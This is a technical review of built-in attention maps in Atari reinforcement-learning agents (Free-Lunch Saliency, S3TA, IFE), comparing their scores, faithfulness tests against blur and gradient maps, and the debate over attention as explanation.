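Breakout has only two walls of bricks, and clearing both gives the maximum score of 864 points. This cap could hide differences between good agents, so Nikulin and colleagues patched the game to make the bricks keep coming back and tested the same agents again. No design gained more than 8%. Sparse FLS scored 663, the network without attention 652 and Dense FLS 534, so the cap had little effect on the comparison.

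### Why the sharper agents scored lower

Dense FLS differs from Sparse FLS in two ways: it has a finer grid, and it uses sum-pooling to save memory. To separate these changes, Nikulin and colleagues added sum-pooling to Sparse FLS without changing its grid. They also tried dividing the weights by their total and moving the FLS module to other places in the network. These are the mean scores:

| Game | Sparse FLS | With sum-pooling | With normalised weights | Module after first layer | Module after every layer |
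|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,634 | 3,356 | 6,584 | 7,468 | 6,588 |
| Breakout | 624 | 520 | 598 | 640 | 633 |
| Enduro | 5,094 | 1,917 | 4,524 | 4,942 | 5,950 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,421 | 4,317 | 3,409 | 4,720 | 4,978 |
| Seaquest | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,161 | 2,181 | 2,083 |
| Space Invaders | 9,359 | 1,847 | 11,206 | 9,395 | 2,855 |

Sum-pooling lowered the score in all six games, by 17% (Breakout) to 80% (Space Invaders). With pooling in both agents, the finer grid made much less difference. Dense FLS scored higher than the pooled Sparse agent in four games, slightly lower in Space Invaders, and much lower only in BeamRider. Most of the score loss with the sharp map therefore seems to come from the pooling that made the map practical.

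Nikulin and colleagues suggest that pooling lowers the score because it discards the positions of objects. But pooling also shrinks the network from 1,836,710 parameters to 263,846, and a smaller network might score lower anyway. They note that Mott and colleagues add position numbers before pooling in S3TA, but they did not try this. Trying it would have helped to separate the two explanations, because position numbers restore the layout without making the network much larger.

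Normalising the weights lowered scores less. It roughly halved the score in Seaquest and cut it by more than a third in Ms. Pac-Man, but the other changes were small or, in Space Invaders, positive. Nikulin and colleagues take these results as evidence against normalisation. However, dividing by the total makes the signal much weaker. For example, 49 equal weights of 0.69 become 0.02 each. Some of the loss may come from this weaker signal rather than from competition between locations.

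The placement results show that a finer grid alone doesn't guarantee a better picture. The grid after the first convolutional layer has 20×20 locations, with receptive fields only 8 pixels wide. Attention at this point requires no pooling and did not significantly change the scores, but Nikulin and colleagues found the maps less coherent than those of Sparse FLS, possibly because one convolution can detect edges and spots but not whole objects. When they put a module after every layer and added up the maps, the result was very blurry.

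They also report that removing the ReLU just before the FLS module severely degrades performance, but their scores do not support this as a general rule. Without the ReLU, Sparse FLS fell from 9,359 to 2,929 in Space Invaders, but it scored 6,777 in BeamRider and 5,049 in Ms. Pac-Man, close to its usual results. Dense FLS improved from 1,368 to 10,052 in Seaquest, with a spread of 11,853.

Nikulin and colleagues, judging by eye, describe the Dense maps as crisp and easy to interpret and the Sparse maps as very coarse. A coarse map can still respond to something small. In one Seaquest sequence, the bottom left corner of the Sparse map lit up as soon as a few pixels of a target appeared at the edge of the screen. The map showed that something in that corner had changed the weights, but a viewer had to look at the screen to see what it was.

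### How free is Free-Lunch Saliency?

The claim that the map is "free" applies only to Sparse FLS and means its agents scored about as well as agents without attention. The mean scores support this, but scores varied so much that a real loss could have gone undetected.

The spreads seem to combine differences between episodes with differences between the five trained agents. Only the agents count as independent tests of the design, because 8,192 more episodes from the same agent cannot show how well another training run would turn out. In the worst case, the whole spread comes from differences between agents. The standard error of the difference in BeamRider would then be

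$$\sqrt{\frac{2569^2 + 2361^2}{5}} \approx 1560$$

The measured loss of 315 points could reflect anything from a true loss of about 3,400, half the score, to a true gain of about 2,800. For Seaquest, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 170 on a gain of 520, so that gain is probably real even in the worst case. The apparent gain in Space Invaders is not reliable because the spread is larger than the mean.

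The FLS module also makes the network 8.9% larger, which might offset some of the loss in score caused by the attention. The version with 1×1 convolutions adds only about 17,000 parameters, or 1%. It scored 1% less than the network without attention in BeamRider and slightly to moderately more in the other five games. The extra parameters in the FLS module are therefore unlikely to be offsetting a large loss.

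Manchin and colleagues also added attention to PPO agents, in ten games with three seeds each and 40 million steps. Their main design beat the agent without attention in half of the games, as one would expect if attention made no difference on average. They also point out that at least one of their six designs beat it in six of the ten games, but choosing the best of six after seeing the scores favours attention.

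These results suggest that attention need not lower the score much when the agent passes the whole weighted grid to its later layers. The attention layer can always use nearly equal weights, which leave the features almost unchanged. S3TA can't preserve the features this way because it reduces the screen to four weighted sums.

### S3TA's scores in 57 games

Mott and colleagues report human-normalised scores, which set random play at 0% and a human player at 100%:

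$$100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

They compared S3TA with two agents without attention. Both use a deeper convolutional network than S3TA, and one also has an LSTM for memory. The table shows the median and mean scores over all games, followed by scores for a few individual games.

| | Without memory | With LSTM | S3TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 284.5% | 45.0% | 407.1% |
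| Mean | 1,479.5% | 1,222.0% | 1,649.0% |
| Amidar | 50.9% | 2.7% | 1,138.9% |
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 0.6% | 546.5% |
| Pong | 118.1% | 2.0% | 118.1% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% | 12.3% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 174.1% | 0.6% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 153.5% | 0.7% |

The LSTM agent is a weak baseline, since it hardly learned to play Pong, one of the easiest Atari games. The agent without memory is a better comparison. S3TA's median is much higher than that agent's, although each agent scored higher than the other in 26 games and they tied in the other five. S3TA's median is higher because some of its wins are in games where the agent without memory scored below or not far above human level.

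Mott and colleagues also trained a single agent to play all 57 games. In this experiment, S3TA scored lower than the agent without memory in 34 games and higher in 22.

S3TA hardly beats random play in Battle Zone, Kangaroo and Tennis, which is a more extreme failure than a general loss of skill would suggest. Mott and colleagues used Battle Zone as one of six games to tune the training settings, but they picked the settings that worked best in the most games, and these may not have suited Battle Zone.

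One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers found these failures puzzling, arguing in a published review that S3TA should do at least as well as an agent without attention because it can learn to spread its weights evenly. This would be true of FLS, but in S3TA even weights average the whole screen. The average of the position numbers is the same on every frame, so the answers would no longer show where anything is, except to the extent that the convolutional features encode it.

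Another reviewer asked whether the attention maps gave any clue to the failures in Chopper Command and James Bond. This would be a good test of the maps' usefulness, because the agent's score already shows that something is wrong, and a developer would want help finding the cause. But Mott and colleagues mainly analyse games that S3TA plays well.

### Do the queries need memory?

Mott and colleagues trained two modified agents on seven games for 2 billion steps to test whether S3TA's top-down queries, which come from memory, improve its score. One agent uses fixed queries, learned during training, for every frame. The other has no queries and weights each location based on the length of its key vector.

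| Game | Fixed queries | Key length | Queries from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 225.7% | 547.5% | 903.6% |
| Asteroids | 88.0% | 126.4% | 541.1% |
| Berzerk | 285.3% | 334.1% | 1,153.9% |
| Enduro | 274.8% | 274.5% | 274.7% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 198.4% | 199.6% | 414.3% |
| Seaquest | 1,435.9% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
| Space Invaders | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% | 3,512.8% |

The median score is 541.1% with queries from memory and about 275% with either alternative. Mott and colleagues report significant drops in six of the seven games when they remove the top-down queries, but Enduro is clearly a tie. In the other five, the top-down queries give a large advantage.

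Seaquest is the exception. Mott and colleagues suggest that its enemies appear in such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. This doesn't explain why the agent that uses key length did almost as badly as the one with memory, or why S3TA, with queries from memory, scored 546.5% in the 57-game experiment and 28.2% here. Seaquest scores may vary a lot between training runs, in which case a single comparison is weak evidence.

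A NeurIPS reviewer raised a more general problem. Unlike fixed queries, queries from memory can reflect what the agent is trying to do and can change over time, and the experiment does not show which of these differences produces the advantage. The reviewer suggested a third agent, whose attention map changes with the time step but does not depend on memory. In its acceptance decision, NeurIPS (2019) asked Mott and colleagues to add some of the experiments that the reviewers had proposed.

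### The 2019 reproduction attempt

Independent training runs would help settle how much S3TA's scores vary. In the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility challenge, participants tried to verify the results of accepted papers. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), participants claimed 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 reports. The reports were meant to explain the method, analyse the findings and draw conclusions about whether the paper was reproducible.

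Participants chose the S3TA paper, among others. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Lovering, 2019) describes a reimplementation from Brown University and links to the code, but gives no scores or verdict. The code may differ from the original in places. For example, Lovering builds the position numbers from cosines, whereas Mott and colleagues use both sines and cosines. Lovering now recommends looking elsewhere for a modern implementation.

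The organisers selected ten reports for publication in the journal ReScience, but the list in *NeurIPS-2019 Reproducibility Challenge* includes none on S3TA. The attempt therefore produced a public implementation but neither confirmed nor contradicted the published scores.

### An agent with non-overlapping filters

Dense FLS has a fine grid but loses the layout, while Sparse FLS keeps the layout but has a coarse grid. The Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE) of Pham and Cangelosi splits the convolutional part of the network into two stages and puts the attention layer between them, with the aim of keeping both the layout and a fine grid.

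The first stage, Human-Understandable Encoding, uses filters that move by their full width, so each pixel belongs to exactly one location's receptive field. With filters 4 pixels wide, for example, an 84×84 frame becomes a 21×21 grid. Two small layers score each location's features, then the agent applies a softmax to the scores and multiplies the features by the resulting weights.

Each location's score depends only on its own patch of the screen, so a highlight marks the patch whose features received the weight. Plain upscaling puts the highlight in the right place.

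The second stage, Agent-Friendly Encoding, processes the whole grid of weighted features with ordinary overlapping convolutions. In the main version, these include residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut around them. The overlapping filters come only after the attention layer, so they do not blur the map.

A convolution uses the same filter at every position, whatever its stride, so non-overlapping filters still share parameters. Pham and Cangelosi are therefore not quite right to say that these filters slow learning because they lose parameter sharing. Non-overlapping filters do lose coverage across the boundaries between patches. If a ball lies half in one patch and half in the next, no filter in the first layer covers the whole ball. The second stage can combine the halves, but by then the agent has assigned the attention weights.

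The map also blurs moving objects. The main IFE agent receives four successive frames as one input, so a moving ball appears in four places and the map shows a trail instead of a single spot.

### How the IFE results were measured

Pham and Cangelosi tested IFE on 57 Atari games, using a fast version of Rainbow and 50 million frames of training. They claim it improves spatial preservation, interpretability and data efficiency, but give numbers only for data efficiency.

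Pham and Cangelosi judged spatial preservation by looking at whether the highlights coincided with objects. They compared IFE with the same kind of agent using overlapping filters in its first stage, and with published pictures of S3TA's maps. In Pong and Enduro, IFE's highlights followed the ball and the cars, while those of the agent with overlapping filters were blurred and sometimes appeared several times for one object. In Space Invaders, one of S3TA's maps was shifted to the top left of the enemies and another to the bottom left. Pham and Cangelosi did not measure these distances, although they could have placed an object at known positions and recorded how far away the brightest point was.

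They attribute the shifts in S3TA's maps to overlapping convolutions, but the displacement formula is unlikely to explain them. The formula assumes that the network adds no padding (blank pixels around the edge of the image). S3TA's grid has 20 columns for a screen 160 pixels wide, and the filter sizes that Mott and colleagues list can produce that grid only with padding. If the padding is equal on both sides, each grid cell's receptive field is centred exactly where upscaling draws the cell. Moreover, an upscaling error would shift every map in the same direction at a given place, but the two Space Invaders maps are shifted in different directions.

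A more likely cause is what Pham and Cangelosi call the one-to-many problem. When receptive fields are 36 pixels wide and spaced 8 pixels apart, up to 25 of them can contain the same small object. The network can learn to use the features at any of these locations, and different attention heads can use different ones. Drawing the map differently cannot correct this, because the weight is at a location whose centre is some distance from the object. Non-overlapping filters solve this problem, so the design has an advantage even if the formula does not explain S3TA's maps.

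Pham and Cangelosi note that interpretability has no standard benchmark, and say they can "intuitively claim" that their own agent's maps are clear and accurate in all 57 games. They find S3TA's maps random or hard to connect to the game in Atlantis, James Bond, Boxing, Chopper Command and others. Nobody rated the maps blind to which agent had produced them.

The claim about all 57 games also depends on repeated training. In some games, the agent got stuck doing nothing, earned no reward and produced blurred maps. Pham and Cangelosi had to run several experiments in games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge to avoid this.

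They measured data efficiency by the human-normalised score after 50 million frames. Their table lists medians above 890% and means below 160%, but these labels must be the wrong way round. If the median were 922%, at least 29 of the 57 games would have scores that high. A mean of 140% would then require the other 28 games to average about −670%, far worse than random play. With the labels swapped, the results are:

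| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow without attention | 139.75% | 922.43% |
| Attention with overlapping filters | 145.99% | 955.48% |
| First stage of IFE only | 133.52% | 896.16% |
| IFE | 157.21% | 944.36% |

IFE has the highest median and the second-highest mean. The first stage alone scores slightly lower than Rainbow without attention, but adding the second stage raises the score above Rainbow's. Pham and Cangelosi call IFE's performance comparable to that of the agent with overlapping filters, which is reasonable because the differences are small and they report no spreads. As with Sparse FLS, the map seems to lower the score little or not at all.

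The comparison with S3TA covers only Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man, Defender and Breakout. In these games, IFE has a median score of 1,549.7% and a mean of 1,969.8%, compared with 1,513.4% and 1,796.6% for S3TA. Pham and Cangelosi say they used so few games because S3TA has no public code and training it takes substantial resources. But their S3TA figures match the scores that Mott and colleagues published, which cover all 57 games. Across all 57, S3TA's median is 407.1%, more than twice IFE's.

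S3TA had much more training, which makes the full comparison unfair to IFE. Pham and Cangelosi put S3TA's training at 200 million frames, four times as many as they used, and Mott and colleagues give 2 billion for the agents in their seven-game experiment. If IFE matches S3TA in six games with so much less training, it learns more efficiently in those games. But some or all of that advantage could come from Rainbow, which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Measuring the feature extractor's contribution would require training both designs with the same algorithm for the same number of frames.

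## Does the map show what the agent uses, and does it agree with post-hoc maps?

Built-in maps seem to have an advantage over post-hoc maps because the agent's decision depends on the attention weights. Mott and colleagues argue that we can therefore be more confident than with other methods that the highlighted regions cause the agent's actions. The evidence for this is mainly two tests on S3TA and a few comparisons with blur maps, all judged by eye.

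### The bottleneck argument

Each attention head in S3TA passes on a weighted sum of the features at all locations, $a = \sum_i w_i v_i$. If the weights stay fixed, raising a feature at location $i$ by 1 raises the sum by $w_i$. These sums are the only route from the current frame to the action, so the agent cannot act on the features at a location to which all four heads give zero weight. A dark region in a post-hoc map doesn't guarantee that the agent isn't using the features there, because it only means that one particular kind of change there had little effect.

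The argument is sound, but it applies to locations on a feature grid, not to pixels. In S3TA, the grid features come from a convolutional LSTM with 3×3 filters, which can carry information one location further at every step. Neighbouring locations are 8 pixels apart, so after ten steps the features at a bright location could depend on something 80 pixels away, half the width of the screen. Nobody has measured how far the trained agent actually carries information this way.

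Zero weight also doesn't mean that the agent ignores a location. Every location's key enters the softmax, and the agent has to compare all the keys with the query to decide where the weight goes. If $x_j$ is the score of location $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j} = w_j\,(v_j - a)$$

When $w_j$ is close to zero, a small change in the score has almost no effect, but a large change can have a substantial one. Suppose a location has 1% of the weight and an enemy appears there, raising the score by 5. The location's weight relative to all the others grows by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, and its share rises to 60%. The agent is therefore barely reading a dark location at the moment, but it may still respond to whatever appears there.

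The argument does not apply to Sparse FLS, because that agent has no bottleneck. Nikulin and colleagues pass the whole weighted grid to a fully connected layer, which has separate parameters for each location. If those parameters are ten times larger for one location than for another, a weight of 0.1 at the first has the same effect as a weight of 1 at the second, given equal features. Brightness is therefore a poor guide to which of two locations matters more. Comparing the same location in two frames is more informative, because the parameters applied to it stay the same. In S3TA, by contrast, the later layers apply the same parameters to a head's answer wherever its contents came from.

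### Weight, contribution and effect

Even behind a bottleneck, the location with the most weight may not contribute the most to the sum. Suppose a head assigns a weight of 0.8 to a location whose only feature is 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a location whose only feature is 2.0. The sum is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.48$, and the second location contributes 0.40 of it.

| | Bright location | Dim location |
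|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Feature value | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Contribution to the sum | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Change in the sum if the feature becomes zero | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| Change in the sum if the head can no longer select the location | +1.52 | −0.38 |

The map is four times brighter at the first location than at the second, but the second location supplies five-sixths of the sum. If the weights stay fixed, removing the feature at the second location changes the sum five times as much as removing the feature at the first.

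The last row gives the opposite ranking. If the head cannot select the bright location, the softmax gives all the weight to the dim one, and the sum jumps from 0.48 to 2.0. If it cannot select the dim location, the sum falls to 0.1. In general, removing location $i$ changes the sum by

$$\Delta a = \frac{w_i\,(a - v_i)}{1 - w_i}$$

The bright location matters by this measure because its weight keeps the large feature at the other location from dominating. The two kinds of removal measure different things, so the example doesn't show that attention weights are simply misleading. Blurring part of the screen combines both kinds of removal, since it changes both the key and the features.

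A real answer in S3TA has 184 numbers, and the later layers may use some of them and ignore others. To estimate a location's contribution to an output $y$, such as the score of one action, one could compute

$$c_i = w_i \sum_c v_{ic}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_c}$$

where $c$ runs over the numbers in the answer. This needs only one backward pass through the decision layers. It combines a built-in map with a gradient, and like other gradient methods it is reliable only where a straight line is a good approximation. Mott and colleagues display the weights alone, and acknowledge that their maps do not necessarily tell the whole story of a decision.

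### Two tests on S3TA

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so 540 locations could supply a lot of information through many tiny weights. To check this, Mott and colleagues changed trained agents' attention during play. In each head, they set every weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight to zero, then rescaled the rest to sum to one. They ran the agents 15 times with this change and 15 times without it.

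| Game | Score with small weights removed, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

Mott and colleagues conclude that removing the small weights does not reduce performance, and that the agent mostly uses information from the bright regions. The scores are consistent with no loss, but they are too uncertain to rule out a moderate one. If the true ratio of the score after removal to the score before is the same in all four games, combining the games' results gives an estimate of about 93%, with an uncertainty of 7 percentage points.

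The effect of the cut also depends on how a head distributes its weight. A head with 90% of its weight on one location loses at most 10%, while a head with equal weights loses nothing because no location falls below the threshold. Between these extremes, the cut could remove a lot. Mott and colleagues do not report how much weight it removed, so it is hard to say how severe the test was.

The test supports the claim that someone watching the maps can usually disregard the faint background. It does not show that the dark parts of the screen are irrelevant, because the agent still computed its weights from every key before the cut. It also does not show that the agent needs the bright parts. Testing that would require removing the largest weights and seeing whether the score drops. Itaya and colleagues came closest to this when they inverted the policy mask of a different agent, but inverting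 a mask also changes the overall strength of the features.

In their other test, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the frames of Seaquest. The fish entered from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. One of the maps became bright on the fish, and the submarine moved towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the pixels the agent received, the shot could not remove it, and the submarine turned back and fired again.

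This is stronger evidence than a map from ordinary play because Mott and colleagues changed the input themselves. Enemies in Seaquest follow a regular pattern, so an agent could learn to turn and fire at fixed times while its map happened to follow the fish. Adding a fish at an unexpected time rules this out for the sequence shown, where the fish caused both the highlight and the shot.

The highlight may not have been necessary for the shot, since an agent without any attention layer would probably shoot at the fish as well. In S3TA, information about the fish has to pass through at least one of the four heads, but not necessarily the one whose map highlights it most clearly, and the features could come from a location beside the fish. Mott and colleagues could have tested this by adding the fish while keeping all four maps as they were without it. If the submarine no longer fired, the shift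 of attention would be necessary for the shot. They also show only one sequence and do not say how often the agent responded this way.

### S3TA's maps and blur maps

Mott and colleagues compared S3TA's attention maps with maps made with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. They let the agent play more than 200 normal frames, then mapped the last frame separately for the policy and the value. They did the same for the baseline agent without attention or memory.

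In Mott and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man example, the policy's blur map was bright around the player's character in both S3TA and the baseline agent. S3TA's map was sharper and matched one of its attention heads. The blur maps for the value differed more. The baseline agent's value depended mostly on the score display, while S3TA's depended on paths further ahead, which another head also highlighted. Mott and colleagues conclude that the attention maps accurately represent where the agent is looking, and that one head mainly affects the policy and the other the value.

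The second conclusion is more interesting because it uses the blur map to link a head to an output, which attention weights alone cannot do. But the evidence is a single example judged by eye, with no measure of overlap. With four heads to choose from, it is also fairly easy to find one that resembles a given blur map.

Comparing S3TA's attention maps with the baseline's blur maps would be a useful control. If they matched as well as they match S3TA's own blur maps, the agreement would reflect the game more than anything specific to S3TA. This is a concern for the policy maps, because both agents' maps highlight the area around the character, which matters to almost any Ms. Pac-Man player. The value maps are better evidence of agreement specific to S3TA, because the two agents' blur maps differ and S3TA's attention fits its own.

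### A reimplementation in which the maps diverged

In the master's thesis *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) looked for overlap between attention maps and blur maps in several agents. One agent, a version of S3TA based on Lovering's public code, mastered only one of the four games George tried, Enduro.

The two kinds of map looked quite different. The attention maps sometimes covered the score display or the player's car, but their brightest regions mostly stayed in the same place from frame to frame. The blur map for the policy followed approaching cars and the curve of the road, while the blur map for the value mostly highlighted the score.

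George then replaced the LSTM that controls the actions with a transformer and removed the convolutional LSTM. The new agent played all four games well, but most of its attention maps still barely responded to the game, so poor play cannot be the only reason for static attention. One head in Pong did follow the ball. In Breakout, the agent dug tunnels through the bricks, and its blur map was bright at the entrance to the tunnel, but its attention maps showed no convincing sign of a focus there.

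These results conflict with those of Mott and colleagues but do not refute them. George trained the S3TA version on Enduro for 30 million steps, compared with 2 billion in Mott and colleagues' seven-game experiment, which included Enduro. The attention in George's agent may therefore not have finished developing. George also rescaled each head's map so that its smallest weight became 0 and its largest became 1. A head whose weights ranged only from 0.008 to 0.009 would appear to have strong red and blue regions, even though it was hardly selecting anything.

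A static attention map can also be accurate. Suppose a head always puts half its weight on the horizon in Enduro. When a car appears there, the weight stays the same, but the features the head returns change, and the action might change too. The blur map would highlight the horizon only when there was a car to blur. The attention map would then show where the head gets its features, and the blur map would show when what is there affects the agent's output.

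The attention and post-hoc maps looked more alike in another of George's agents, a vision transformer that divides the screen into patches. It relates each patch first to the same place in earlier frames and then to other patches in the current frame. In Pong, the bright areas of the attention map followed the ball, and the blur map became brighter as the ball approached the agent's paddle. In Breakout, one attention head stayed on the top corners of the wall, where the agent was trying to tunnel. George again compared the maps by eye and did not calculate their overlap for any of the agents.

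Another version used attention across both space and time, so its weights also covered earlier frames. In Pong and Breakout, much of the weight fell on frames a constant number of steps behind the current one. George suspects that the agent had learned to use a fixed delay instead of responding to important events. A blur map of the current frame could not have revealed this pattern, because the method leaves the earlier frames unchanged.

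### Studies that compare only post-hoc maps

Pandev did not compare the transformer agent's Grad-CAM and relevance maps with its attention weights. The agent had four layers of eight heads each, which gave 32 sets of weights to examine. Pandev left visualising attention over time to future work.

The terminology makes this easy to miss. Pandev uses "attention" for what the post-hoc maps show, and "attention diversity" for how widely they spread over the screen. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also uses "attention" this way. Its measurements come mainly from relevance propagation, with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation as checks, and none of them are attention weights.

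*Attention Trajectories* offers a way to compare maps numerically instead of by eye. Its method labels the pixels of each object in a fixed set of 50 frames, sums the relevance within each object, and averages the sums over the frames. This produces a profile with one number per object, which researchers can track during training. Researchers could sum attention weights in the same way and compare them with a post-hoc profile of the same agent. The paper warns that saliency maps have no ground truth and that such profiles alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature. It therefore combines them with tests of behaviour, such as changing the colours in Breakout.

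### How both maps can be right

An attention weight measures how strongly a head reads a location. A perturbation map measures how much an output changes after a particular kind of damage. These can differ for several reasons, even if both maps are accurate:

| Situation | Attention weight | Blur map |
|---|---|---|
| The agent watches an empty place in case something appears | High | Near zero, because blurring black background leaves it black |
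| Two objects provide the same information | Can be high on both | Low on each, because the other is still visible |
| A head affects the value but hardly affects the policy | High | High for the value, low for the policy |
| A location has little weight but very large features | Low | Can be high |
| The agent still remembers an object from earlier frames | Can be high | Low, because blurring one frame leaves the memory intact |

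Attention to an empty place is the clearest case, and S3TA's trip wires beside the ship in Space Invaders may be an example. To test whether the agent monitors such a spot, a researcher would have to add an object there, as Mott and colleagues did with the fish. If a bullet added there made the ship move, but the same bullet at the same distance elsewhere did not, the attention map would have shown a real dependence that the blur map missed.

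Maps sometimes disagree because one of them is misleading. An attention map can highlight the wrong place because of how the attention grid was enlarged, and a gradient can be zero at an object whose removal would change the action. If one map indicates that the agent relies on the ball and another indicates that it doesn't, the next step is to hide or move the ball and see whether the agent's action changes.

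### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study language models have debated attention weights at greater length. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the debate mostly concerns text classifiers in which a recurrent network processes a sentence in both directions and a single attention layer weights the words. Apart from constant terms, the layer typically scores each word with the formula that Sorokin and colleagues used to score locations in their Atari agent, with a query in place of the agent's memory.

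*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tests two things one might expect if attention weights explained a prediction. One is that the weights agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is missing. They found no consistent correlation, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

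The other expectation is that different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this by shuffling the weights at random, and by searching for "adversarial" weights that were as different as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly the same. They often found such weights. A heat map of the adversarial weights would highlight different words for practically the same prediction, so they doubt that the original map explains the prediction.

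*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) disputes both inferences. The first assumes what Wiegreffe and Pinter call consistency, that a valid explanation has to correlate with other measures. The second assumes exclusivity, that an explanation is valid only if no alternative would produce the same output. The paper also proposes a simple diagnostic network to check whether a set of weights is valid. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the adversarial weights worked less reliably than the learned ones, which suggests that the learned weights contain real information.

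Wiegreffe and Pinter offer four tests for when attention can serve as an explanation. In one, they successfully trained models to use alternative weights, which *The elephant in the interpretability room* takes as a sign that attention is not always faithful. The same paper cites Serrano and Smith, who modified attention weights and found that the largest often did not mark the features most important to the prediction, and mentions a method for producing deceptive weights. Its subtitle, "Why use attention as explanation when we have saliency methods?", suggests using post-hoc methods instead.

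Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks in which attention weights correlate with feature importance. They tested whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention cannot be used as an explanation. But trust is a poor test of faithfulness, because an accurate map of an agent that relies on the score display, for instance, ought to reduce trust.

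### Which arguments apply to agents?

The argument from correlation is weaker for agents than for text models. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that gradients and leave-one-out scores correlate well with each other in the text experiments, which makes them a reasonable standard for judging attention. For agents, post-hoc methods can produce different maps, according to *Attention Trajectories*, so no single method is an obvious standard. If attention weights disagreed with one such map, either could be wrong. Attention to empty places also lowers the correlation, even when that attention is useful.

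The argument from alternative weights applies more to S3TA than to Sorokin and colleagues' agent. In S3TA, a head has 540 weights and an answer has 184 numbers. Keeping the answer the same and the weights summing to one imposes 185 conditions, which leaves at least 355 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the answer. These shifts may be small, especially if most of the weight is on one distinctive object. Sorokin and colleagues' agent has only 49 weights and an answer of 256 numbers, so usually no other weights give exactly the same answer.

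However, S3TA could not produce most of these alternatives itself. It computes each map from a query of 72 numbers, and adjusting 72 numbers is generally not enough to keep 184 others fixed. This supports a reply to Jain and Wallace that a researcher who sets weights by hand on one frame may learn little about an agent that has to compute them.

But the reply is limited, because the agent could receive different answers and still choose the same action. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the policy and value together contain at most 19 numbers, while the four queries contain 288. Many different queries, with different maps, could therefore produce the same policy and value on a given frame. The answers also enter the agent's memory, so different answers might lead to different actions later. An adversarial test for agents should run for whole episodes and compare scores, as Mott and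 colleagues did when they removed the small weights.

A map can accurately record what a head read even if reading something else would have led to the same action. It therefore supports the claim that the agent got most of that head's information from a certain location, but not that the agent would have acted differently without that location.

Of the problems found in text classifiers, mixed information carries over most directly to agents. In the classifiers, each word's features already contain information about the rest of the sentence. Convolution and memory mix information in a similar way in agents, and transformers add more mixing in every layer. Deceptive attention weights are also possible in principle. Training for reward doesn't obviously produce them, but a designer who wanted reassuring maps could add that goal to the training.

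### No common test so far

The most direct comparison would score one agent's attention weights and several of its post-hoc maps on the same measure of faithfulness. A limited search found no study that does this.

The nearest match is *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* by Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022). They trained a deep Q-network to steer a robot around furniture using three actions (forward, left and right). They then froze the network and attached an attention branch to its convolutional layers. They trained the branch to predict the frozen network's choice of action, and averaged the branch's last feature maps to get a saliency map.

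Maruyama and colleagues compared this map with random maps and with VisualBackProp, a post-hoc method that merges the feature maps of all the convolutional layers. They deleted each map's brightest regions first and measured how quickly accuracy fell, counting an action as correct if it matched the Q-network's original action. They also did the reverse, inserting the brightest regions first. The attention branch's map did best on both measures.

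The branch has no influence on the robot's actions, so this is not a comparison between built-in and post-hoc maps. The paper does not make clear whether it measured the accuracy of the Q-network or of the branch after each deletion. Only the Q-network's accuracy would test whether the map is faithful to the network that drives the robot. VisualBackProp is also a fairly easy method to beat, since its maps looked much the same for all three actions.

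Running the insertion test of Huber and colleagues on S3TA would come closer, but researchers would first have to combine four attention maps into one ranking of pixels. Adding up the weights would treat all the heads as equally important, although one may mainly affect the policy and another the value. The test would also favour perturbation maps, because they are made by altering the frame in a similar way. And highlighting a trip wire would not improve a map's score, because restoring a patch of black background to a black frame changes nothing. A fairer comparison would add a second test, in which researchers paste objects into the places that each map ranks highest and measure how much the policy changes.

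## Do the maps match where human players look?

Researchers can also compare a saliency map with where people look when they play the same game. On average, attention maps and perturbation maps both agree with human gaze better than chance, but only weakly. Even close agreement would not show that a map is faithful to the agent.

### Recording human gaze

Most of this research uses Atari-HEAD, a public dataset of people playing Atari games in front of an eye tracker. To build it, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded 117 hours of play by four amateurs in 20 games. The tracker took 1,000 readings a second, and its average error at the end of a session was about 0.56 cm on a screen 64.6 cm wide.

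Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, and people take 250–300 milliseconds to react, so a player's key press is often a response to a frame that has already passed. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the game wait at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held the key down, the game ran at 20 frames a second. Players had time to look around before they acted, and they scored well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they averaged 28,031 points in 15 minutes, compared with about 15,700 in an earlier human benchmark.

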